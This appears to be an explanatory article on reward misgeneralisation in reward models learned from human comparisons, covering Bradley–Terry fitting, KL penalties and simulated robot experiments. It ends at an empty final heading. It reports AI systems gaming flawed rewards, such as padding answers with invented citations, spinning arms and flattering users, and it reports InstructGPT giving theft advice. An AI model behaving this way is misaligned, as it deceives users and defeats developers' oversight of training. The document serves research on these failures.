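# Reward misgeneralisation: why reward models learned from human preferences fail where feedback is missing

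## How a reward function is learned from human comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour in place of a person. Developers fit it to a limited number of human judgements, then use its scores to train a second system, such as a chatbot, mostly on behaviour that nobody has judged. Reward misgeneralisation occurs when a reward model fits its human judgements, even correct ones, but wrongly scores behaviour in situations those judgements did not cover. A reward model with this fault can still do well on tests that resemble its training data.

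### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to teach the Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator, to move using only human judgements. The program that controls the robot is the *agent*. At each step the simulation is in some *state*, which describes where the robot is, how its joints are bent and how fast everything is moving. The agent takes an *action* by choosing how hard to turn each joint, and the simulator works out the next state. A run of states and actions is a *trajectory*. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its *policy*, usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability in each state. The *reward* is a number for each step, higher when the step is better. For the Hopper, it might be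 the speed at which the robot moves to the right.

Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected total reward,

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where s and a are the states and actions and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.995 for their robots, so a reward a hundred steps ahead counted for about 61% of the same reward now.

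The average in this formula runs over the trajectories that the policy produces. A Hopper that falls over at once never reaches the states in which a competent Hopper spends its time. As the policy improves, it reaches new states, and the reward function has to give sensible values there too.

Textbook problems don't have this difficulty because the reward comes with the task. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and this rule works equally well however long the thermostat runs.

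### Why people compare

Few tasks have a reward as easy to write down as the thermostat's. To have a robot scramble an egg, someone would have to express a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simple formula that roughly captures the aim will often produce behaviour that scores well without being what the formula's author wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but cannot easily demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and looks nothing like a human one. People can usually recognise the right behaviour when they watch it, though. The Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, and it is unclear what formula would have rewarded a backflip.

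Reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score every step would be far too expensive. Instead, people judge a small sample, and a network fitted to their judgements, called the reward model, scores everything else.

Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested comparisons without human inconsistency, using a simulated judge that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, reward models fitted to comparisons worked much better than those fitted to the true total rewards, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither kind of data was consistently better. The main reason to use comparisons is therefore that people find them easier to give consistently, since the advantage seen with the simulated judge holds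 only for some tasks.

With language models, it is also easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert notes that some projects collect finer judgements, for example on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but usually reduce them to a choice between A and B before training.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, researchers need an assumption about how a person's choice depends on reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let R(A) be the total of the reward model's scores over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

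P(A over B) = exp R(A) / [exp R(A) + exp R(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp[−(R(A) − R(B))])

Chess ratings work in the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 5 and clip B a total of 3. The difference is 2, and 1 / (1 + e⁻²) is about 0.88, so the model predicts that a person will choose A 88% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 0.5 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Totals of 105 and 103 would also give 0.88, because the formula uses only the difference. Researchers therefore set the average score, typically to zero.

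Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

loss = −[ μ log P(A over B) + (1 − μ) log P(B over A) ]

with μ equal to 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and ½ for a tie. In the example, a person who chooses A adds 0.13 to the loss, and a person who chooses B adds 2.13. The force with which a label pulls on the score difference equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice: 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. Surprising labels therefore move the model about seven times as hard as expected ones.

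Each label applies to a whole clip, which lasted between 15 and 60 steps in the robot experiments, depending on the task. The person never says which step made the difference, so the fitting procedure divides the reward among the steps in whatever way reproduces the person's choices. The loss is computed only on clips that somebody compared, so two reward models that give those clips the same rewards have the same loss, however much their rewards differ for other behaviour.

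People also make mistakes, but the plain formula assigns almost no probability to a mistake on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to about 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

### The training loop

The method runs three processes side by side. In the first, the policy acts in the simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward predicted by the reward model. In the second, the software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person to compare. In the third, the software refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the first process then uses the updated model's scores.

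The contractors who judged the Hopper were told to prefer the clip in which the centre of the robot moved further to the right or, if the two were roughly level on that, the clip in which the centre was higher. They could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the software discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". They were told to judge only what happened in the clip, not how the robot had got there.

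When judgements are scarce, it matters which pairs people compare and when. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. In the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy at the start. They collected the rest throughout training, at a falling rate, so that people were always judging some of the current policy's behaviour. Without these newer comparisons, the method could fail badly.

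The paper reports that people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and its appendix allows a closer estimate for the Atari games. People made 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips, covering at most 275,000 of the 50 million training steps. That is about 0.55%, or roughly five hours of footage out of more than 900 hours of play. For the rest, the policy learned from the reward model's scores alone.

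### The same method for language models

For a chatbot or a summariser, the state is a prompt, the action is a complete answer, and the trajectory ends after that answer. The reward model gives one score to the whole answer. The policy starts as a language model that can already write, rather than as a network that behaves randomly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early example, had people pick the best of four answers, fitted a reward model to their choices and trained the language model to score highly on it.

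In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained a language model to imitate human-written summaries. They then collected 64,832 comparisons in which a person chose the better of two summaries of the same post. The reward model was a copy of that language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and they fitted it with the Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries with high scores.

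Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended this to general requests and produced InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. To get more comparisons from each labeller, they asked for rankings of four to nine answers at a time, which gave between six and 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. A dataset can therefore hold less separate human judgement than its number of comparisons suggests.

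The language-model version adds one important term to the reward. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy is trained on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the current policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second reason implies that the reward model's scores are trustworthy only near its training data. According to Lambert, most implementations still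 used this penalty in 2026.

How much protection it gives depends on β, as the mathematics makes plain. The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) × exp[ r(x, y) / β ]

Suppose β = 0.1 and two answers were equally likely at the start. If the reward model scores one of them half a point higher, the best policy under this objective will produce it about 150 times as often as the other. This happens whether the half point reflects a real difference in quality or an error in the reward model. A larger β would reduce the effect of both errors and correct scores.

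Direct preference optimisation is based on the same formula. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) train the policy on the comparisons with a single cross-entropy loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy still defines an implicit reward, β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], which replaces the reward model's score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

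Learning from preferences is now one stage in a longer sequence that usually begins with imitation of good answers and often includes reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Where a learned reward model supplies the score, human judgements are as sparse as they were in the Atari games. In the summarisation work, the 64,832 comparisons covered at most about 130,000 summaries, some written by people and some by earlier models. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the same project, reports that the policy then trained on a million episodes, each with one summary and one score from the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train their reward model and then 31,000 prompts without human labels to train the policy. Most of their comparisons involved answers from models that had only been through the imitation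 stage. The reward model therefore extrapolates almost every score used to train the policy from relatively few human judgements, many of them about a different policy's behaviour.

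## What reward misgeneralisation is and how it differs from similar failures

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in their survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reward models can generalise badly "even from correctly-labeled training data". Many reward functions agree with the comparisons, and training may settle on one that rewards something that merely accompanied good behaviour. The survey classes this as a fundamental problem, meaning that removing it entirely would require a different method.

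Pitis (2023), in *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and Other Sequence Models*, lists reward misgeneralisation, model misspecification and ambiguous preferences as three ways a reward model can fail. Comparisons from new situations can help a reward model that has misgeneralised. They help much less when the model is misspecified because it rests on a false assumption about how people choose, or when preferences are ambiguous because they depend on context that nobody recorded.

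Researchers do not use these terms consistently. The definition of reward misgeneralisation from Casper and colleagues covers any wrong lesson that fits the feedback. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use the term more narrowly, for reward models that overfit to irrelevant features such as the length of an answer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the term goal misgeneralisation to reward models that rely on length and formatting, although most other work treats goal misgeneralisation as a fault in the policy.

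### A test in three parts

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the idea testable by experiment. They use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a reward model has low error on test comparisons but a policy trained on its scores does badly under the true reward. Their check needs a task with a known true reward, such as a robot simulation. They train one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward, then make three measurements.

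Error on held-out comparisons measures how well the reward model predicts comparisons that were not used to fit it. Low error rules out overfitting in the usual sense of memorising the training pairs, as well as too little data or too small a network. But the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they share its accidental patterns. If the better answers in both sets are longer, a reward model that scores length will still have low error. Held-out comparisons of this kind will therefore not detect what Miao and colleagues call overfitting to length.

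The true reward a policy earns can show whether the reward model's errors matter. Some errors are harmless, such as scoring every answer two points too high or misjudging behaviour that no policy would choose. If the policy trained on the reward model earns a poor true reward and a comparison policy does not, harmless errors cannot be the explanation.

Reinforcement learning often fails to find a good policy even when the reward is right, so a poor result may be due to training rather than the reward model. Comparing the reward model's scores for the bad policy and a good one helps distinguish the two. If the good policy scores higher, training missed a policy that the reward model correctly ranked as better. If the bad policy scores higher, the fault is in the reward model, because training found a policy that it scored highly. On a simulated reaching task, the reward model ranked 96.6%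 of test comparisons correctly, yet it scored the bad policy at 45.0 and the good one at 3.4, when their true rewards were −42.7 and −5.6 respectively.

The definition from Casper and colleagues also requires the labels to be correct, but the test does not. Tien and colleagues met this condition in their main experiments by taking labels from the true reward, but they also use the word "misidentification" for reward models fitted to noisy labels.

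It is also hard to run where it would be most useful. A chatbot usually has no true reward to measure, so developers train a policy on the reward model and ask people to rate the result. Casper and colleagues point out that human approval is then used for both training and evaluation, so the two tend to fail together.

### Neighbouring failures

A hypothetical chatbot that answers medical questions can fail in several ways that look alike from the outside. The last column shows the score its bad answers would get from the reward used in training.

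| Failure | What happens | Score of the bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward misgeneralisation | In every comparison the accurate answer also cited a source, and the reward model learned to score citations | High |
| Wrong assumption about choice | Doctors and patients wanted different answers, but the developers fitted one reward model as if a single person had judged | High if they suit the majority |
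| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward is right, but every user in training had guessed the diagnosis correctly, and the policy learned to repeat the guess | Low |
| Incompetence | The policy produces garbled text when a question comes in an unfamiliar language | Low |
| Reward hacking | The policy fills its answers with invented citations because they raise its score | High, whatever caused the error |

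### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice reflects a difference in reward, plus noise. Casper and colleagues call the usual approach doubly misspecified, because a single reward function may not capture even one person's values and cannot capture those of many people who disagree. In three projects they cite, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. The standard method treats the disagreement as noise, so the reward model learns the majority's preferences.

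One of their examples shows how this produces a wrong reward without any extrapolation. An evaluator always values action A at 1. The evaluator values action B at 10 on 40% of occasions, but overlooks its merits on the other 60% and values it at 0. If the evaluator always picks whichever looks better, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula sets A's reward above B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Yet B is worth 4 on average, even by the evaluator's valuations. More comparisons of A with B would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. Misgeneralisation, by contrast, appears where there were no comparisons.

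Ambiguous preferences are a related problem. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, note that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor, which the prompt often leaves open. They show that the reward model's error on a pair of answers has an upper limit made of two parts:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

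Here Δ is the true difference in value between the two answers, and Δ̂ is the reward model's estimate of it. Similarly, c is the real context, and ĉ is the context the reward model in effect assumes. Suppose a doctor is asking, and the technical answer is better by 2. The reward model would estimate 1.5 if the prompt included this context, but without it the model assumes a layperson and estimates −1. The total error is 3, of which 2.5 comes from assuming the wrong context and 0.5 from misjudging the answers even in the right one. Only the 0.5 could be misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because stating the context would remove the other 2.5.

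In practice, the two parts are harder to separate. Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses the preference, and found that existing models sometimes failed to fully account for the context even when given it.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens one stage later. The reward is correct throughout training, but the policy learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers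 placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually going past the coin.

On every training level, going right and going to the coin earned the same reward, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved generalisation. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information and generalised to the coin.

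Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure from a bad reward by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the reward function used in training. An agent that misses the coin gets 0, so the reward function was right and the policy is at fault. If the unwanted behaviour scores highly, the reward function is at fault. The same check works when the reward function is a learned model.

In CoinRun, the agent's training also used a *critic*, a learned network that predicts how much reward lies ahead. The critic predicted high reward at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, even though the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall. The critic and the policy had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's error resembles reward misgeneralisation, but differs because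 the critic only predicts reward. The game defined the reward, and it still awarded 10 for the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general pattern as two functions that do equally well on the training data but differ elsewhere. The function is the policy in goal misgeneralisation and the reward model in reward misgeneralisation, which is probably why people confuse the terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misspecification, where the goal given to a model is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one, from goal misgeneralisation, where the model learns the wrong lesson from its training data. A misgeneralised reward model fits both descriptions, because it has learned the wrong lesson from its own data and then gives the policy an imperfect goal.

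The remedies differ too. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training in levels that separate the true goal from its substitutes, and assumes that the reward in those levels is reliable. This is reasonable when the reward is specified directly, such as 10 points for a coin. But human comparisons may not cover these unusual levels, so a learned reward may be unreliable there.

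Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell which failure occurred. InstructGPT, trained from human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful requests, so the policy learned to be informative whatever the question. But the labellers were told to put helpfulness first during training and may have preferred such answers, in which case the policy behaved as the feedback had trained it to. One of InstructGPT's authors guessed that labellers were divided. Labellers might instead have favoured a refusal, while the reward model, having seen few such cases, scored the advice highly anyway. A low score from the reward model would suggest that the policy was the cause. A high score would leave the labels and the reward model as possible causes, and new human judgements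 on similar requests could show which was responsible.

### Reward hacking and plain incompetence

Reward hacking is something a policy does with a faulty reward. In the formal definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, two reward functions form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement by one measure and is a loss by the other. The definition applies equally to learned and handwritten rewards.

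Their cleaning robot example shows that a reward can be wrong without being exploitable. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1 each. A stand-in reward that counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic, truly worth 1, above cleaning the other two rooms, truly worth 2. The first stand-in is not exploitable here because the robot makes fixed choices. If the policies include every possible way of choosing at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

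A policy could in principle exploit almost any error in a reward model, but training has to find that policy. A reward model can misgeneralise before any policy exists, and a cautious or badly trained policy may never exploit its errors. Reward hacking does not prove misgeneralisation, either. Casper and colleagues also trace hacking to misspecification, imperfect fitting, and the difference between what people approve of and what benefits them.

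Incompetence is easier to recognise. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a partner that took the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties. Because it followed so well, it did much worse than an agent that moved at random.

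Langosco and colleagues tried to measure the difference in a small grid world by testing whether a goal or a fixed routine better explained a policy's path. Their formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that the misgeneralising policy was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for a policy that had merely got stuck. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For reward models, the ranking check from Tien and colleagues serves a similar purpose with less computation, since a policy that is just bad at its task should also score badly on the reward model.

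### When raters like flattery

Suppose raters favour answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, and the reward model learns to score agreement highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call this tilt towards agreement "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". On this view, the reward model has learned the raters' preferences accurately, and the fault is in the feedback. They would call the same tilt a specification failure if it appeared in a program that checks answers. The definition from Casper and colleagues also places the fault in the feedback, because the labels were incorrect.

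The three-part test wrongly classifies this case as misgeneralisation. The reward model meets all three conditions because it predicts held-out judgements by the same raters, the policy trained on it flatters people at the expense of the truth, and it ranks that policy above an honest one. Using the test to diagnose misgeneralisation therefore also requires checking the labels against the true reward.

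Real preference data don't settle whether reward models learn to favour flattery faithfully from raters or through misgeneralisation. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing flattering answer over a correct one, which fits faithful learning. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which examined three collections of human comparisons, found only a modest average preference for validating answers, with many ties. The largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that learns from deserved agreement and then rewards agreement with false claims has misgeneralised. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need raters' judgements on prompts where the user is wrong. If the raters choose the correction and the reward model scores the flattery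 higher, the raters did not cause the error. The same reward model could easily have both faults.

### When no data could have excluded the error

Training data are usually consistent with more than one natural way to generalise, though the word "misgeneralisation" can suggest that there was only one and the learner missed it. In CoinRun, "go right" fit the training levels as well as "get the coin". A generalisation is wrong when it differs from what people wanted, which can happen even when the learner's inference from the data was reasonable.

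The post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* similarly argues that, for agents, the term lumps together an AI that really cares about making people happy, and later does so by drugging them, with an AI that only acted as if it cared because of a balance of other goals. A reward model has no goals behind its scores, so this confusion does not arise for it, but the question of what the data could have shown remains.

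Casper and colleagues count errors as reward misgeneralisation even if they would survive unlimited training data, since several reward functions may still fit that data. That seems right for errors in situations the feedback doesn't cover, but it stretches the term when the reward model lacks the information it needs. Suppose a robot feeds a patient who cares about the food's temperature, which the robot's sensors don't record. Two clips can then look identical to the reward model but deserve different rewards, and no number of comparisons will teach it to tell them apart unless the robot gets a temperature sensor. Tien and colleagues include hidden causes like this among the factors that worsen misidentification. But the scores will be wrong even for meals that people have judged, so it makes more sense to call this a fault in the model's inputs.

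## Why comparisons do not settle what the reward is

A set of comparisons usually fits more than one reward function. Some of this ambiguity would remain even if people compared everything they could, but most of what remained would be harmless. The more dangerous ambiguity comes from limited data in which several features vary together.

### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Because only score differences affect the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to comparisons between answers to the same prompt x can add any function of the prompt to its scores:

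r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

For two answers A and B, the added term cancels:

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

A reward model could add 100 to the score of every answer about poetry and subtract 100 from the score of every answer about medicine without changing its predictions or its loss. Setting the average score to zero removes only one constant for the whole dataset, so shifts that differ between prompts remain.

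This offset is harmless when a chatbot answers single questions. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, it multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt by the same factor, exp[f(x)/β], which cancels because the probabilities must sum to 1. It does matter if someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by discarding every answer below a threshold. It also matters if training adds up scores over a conversation, because the chatbot could gain 200 points a turn by steering the user from medicine to poetry.

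*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what several kinds of feedback can determine about a reward function. A reward function is *partially identifiable* when other reward functions would produce exactly the same data, however much was collected. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and people who choose exactly as the model of choice predicts.

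In the best case, people judge every possible pair of clips many times, including clips of a single step, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. These choices then determine the reward of every step that can occur, but not the rewards of impossible steps. If people prefer a step to an empty clip 88% of the time, its reward is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

Comparisons of complete trajectories reveal less. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ could then include an extra term,

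γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ assigns a number to each state. Researchers call this *potential shaping*. If Φ measures how close a robot is to a door, the robot gains reward as it approaches and loses it again as it retreats. Added up with discounting over a whole trajectory, the terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started, so no policy can profit from them. The offset for each prompt arises in the same way, because people only compare answers that share a starting point. If they also compared trajectories from different starts, their choices would show any difference in Φ between those starts.

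Perfectly consistent judges reveal less about the reward than inconsistent ones, because their choices show only which item is better. When a judge sometimes picks the worse item, how often they pick A over B also shows how much better A is. Suppose a feeding robot can spill the food, deliver half a spoonful or deliver a full one, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A fast movement that delivers a full spoonful half the time and otherwise spills averages 1.5, so it is better than a slow one that always delivers half, which earns 1. If the rewards are instead 0, 1 and 1.5, the order of the outcomes is the same, but the fast movement averages only 0.75 and the slow one is better. Skalse and colleagues show that in some environments even unlimited comparisons without noise cannot distinguish between rewards that differ in this way.

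| What may remain open | In the same environment | In a changed environment |
|---|---|---|
| A constant for each prompt | Harmless for choosing one answer | Matters if answers influence later prompts |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless if the discount factor stays the same |
| The overall scale | Harmless, except that it alters the strength of a KL penalty | The same |
| The spacing between ranked outcomes | Matters when outcomes are random | Matters when outcomes are random |
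| Rewards for steps that cannot be reached | Harmless | Matters once the steps can be reached |

The last row matters most for reward misgeneralisation. If a policy moves to an environment where it can reach very different states, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to extrapolate.

Even a small change in the environment can make a reward learned from demonstrations misleading. Suppose a button opens a left or a right door with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for either door, and another gives 11 for the left and −9 for the right. Pressing the button is worth 1 on average under both, and Skalse and colleagues show that an expert's behaviour cannot distinguish them. In a building where the left door opens 90% of the time, pressing the button is worth 1 under the first reward and 9 under the second. They prove that the learned reward can take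 any value wherever the dynamics have changed in this way. Comparisons of clips avoid this particular problem, since the judge sees which door opened. The problem also disappears if the reward can depend only on the state and the action, and not on the resulting state.

### Features that vary together

No real dataset contains every possible pair. Suppose a robot is learning to feed a patient, and its sensors record the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head. The mouth is at 0, negative positions are in front of it and positive ones lead behind the head. Every recorded clip ends with the spoon at −3, −2 or −1, and people always prefer the clip that ends closer to the mouth. Two simple rewards fit their choices:

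| Spoon position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed position | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Minus the distance | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The two rewards are identical at every recorded position, so a million more comparisons of those positions would not distinguish them. But the signed position gives a higher reward for holding the spoon behind the patient's head than for putting it in the mouth. One comparison between 0 and +2 would help distinguish them, because the probability that a person prefers +2 is 88% under the signed position and 12% under minus the distance.

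In *causal confusion*, the general name for this failure, a model relies on a feature that was correlated with the cause of people's choices, or combines the right features in a way that happened to work on the training data.

### Three simulated robots

Tien and colleagues found this fault in a simulated feeding robot. They also studied Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target, and a robot that scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took an expert policy, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 trajectories of varying quality. They paired every trajectory with every other and labelled the 52,326 pairs using the true reward. They tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then used it to train a policy for a million steps.

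| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the policy trained on it higher than the policy trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, it scored them at 277 and 124, but their true rewards were −27 and 129.

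The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and even behind it. Most recorded trajectories had approached from the front, and the reward model had learned something close to the signed position. The Reacher arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and the policy turned this small error into a very large score by spinning much faster than any recorded arm. The scratching robot waved the end of its arm in a circle near the itch.

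More comparisons helped in one task, feeding, where success rose from 6% to 44% and then 60% as the dataset grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326 pairs. Success at Reacher rose from 4% to 10%, and success at itch scratching never got above about 1%. The pairs overlapped heavily, as in InstructGPT's rankings, because the three datasets contained only 40, 120 and 324 trajectories.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, was an exception. With the largest dataset, the reward model correctly scored the good policy far above the policy trained on it (816 against 191), so the trained policy's poor performance was due to reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute this exception to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

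### Distractors, network size, noise and missing information

The true reward in Reacher depends on the distance to the target and the effort of the joints. The reward model also received *distractor features*, such as joint angles and velocities, which had no effect on the true reward. Removing them all greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained. Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading quantity was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed.

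Larger networks gave no consistent benefit. Performance improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task, with the largest dataset. On Reacher, it first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. Tien and colleagues also measured the distance between some learned rewards and the true reward using EPIC, which ignores differences in scale and potential shaping. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

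To test label noise, they simulated four kinds of imperfect judge. One chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, one gave less weight to the earlier part of a trajectory, one skipped pairs in which both trajectories were bad, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Policies got much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. With the Bradley–Terry judge and the judge who skipped pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels. The Bradley–Terry judge mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, yet more comparisons from this judge seemed to make the policy worse. Noise and distractors together did more harm than either alone.

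Hiding relevant information did even more damage. When the feeding reward model could not observe what happened to the food, the policy trained on it brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the contents, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy with the same restricted view, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot could feed well without the information that the reward model needed to judge the feeding. With full information, the learned reward in this test led to 97% success, compared with 60% in the main experiment, probably because the test used a larger network. The feeding failure is therefore easier to fix than the main result suggests.

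In the itch-scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the previous contact and does not press too hard. The reward model had all the measurements needed to identify a scratch, but it still failed with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched. Reinforcement learning on the true reward had solved the task without this input, which suggests that the difficulty was in learning the rule from comparisons of whole trajectories.

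### Reward confusion in fixed datasets

In offline preference learning, all the trajectories are recorded in advance, so accidental patterns in them remain. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study the resulting problem, which they call reward confusion. In some tasks, the agent carried a glass of water that rippled when the agent moved and settled when it stopped. Recorded agents that went straight to the goal also stopped there, so calm water predicted success, and a reward model could learn to reward standing still anywhere. In other tasks, the goal had a misleading position or colour in 90% of the training environments.

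Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose which recorded trajectory a person ranks next by how much the answer should reduce the model's uncertainty. They then insert it into a sorted list, so that one placement implies comparisons with all the others. With the same number of human judgements as standard training, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7 on a task with lava to avoid, but barely changed, from 1.58 to 1.67, on a task that involved finding the right door. Each result averages five runs, and the difference came mainly from how many runs had learned the wrong feature. They describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong, and two other methods for choosing comparisons were often no better than the standard one. The remedy can also work only if some of the recorded trajectories break the misleading pattern.

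In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot tasks that involved handling the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training. When the task was to pick up a cube, a standard reward model ranked 98% of comparisons correctly with the training colours, but only 54% after the researchers swapped them. The accuracy of a model that worked from camera images fell from 83% to 17%, well below chance, so it had mostly learned to favour a colour.

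### Would more varied data or better features solve the problem?

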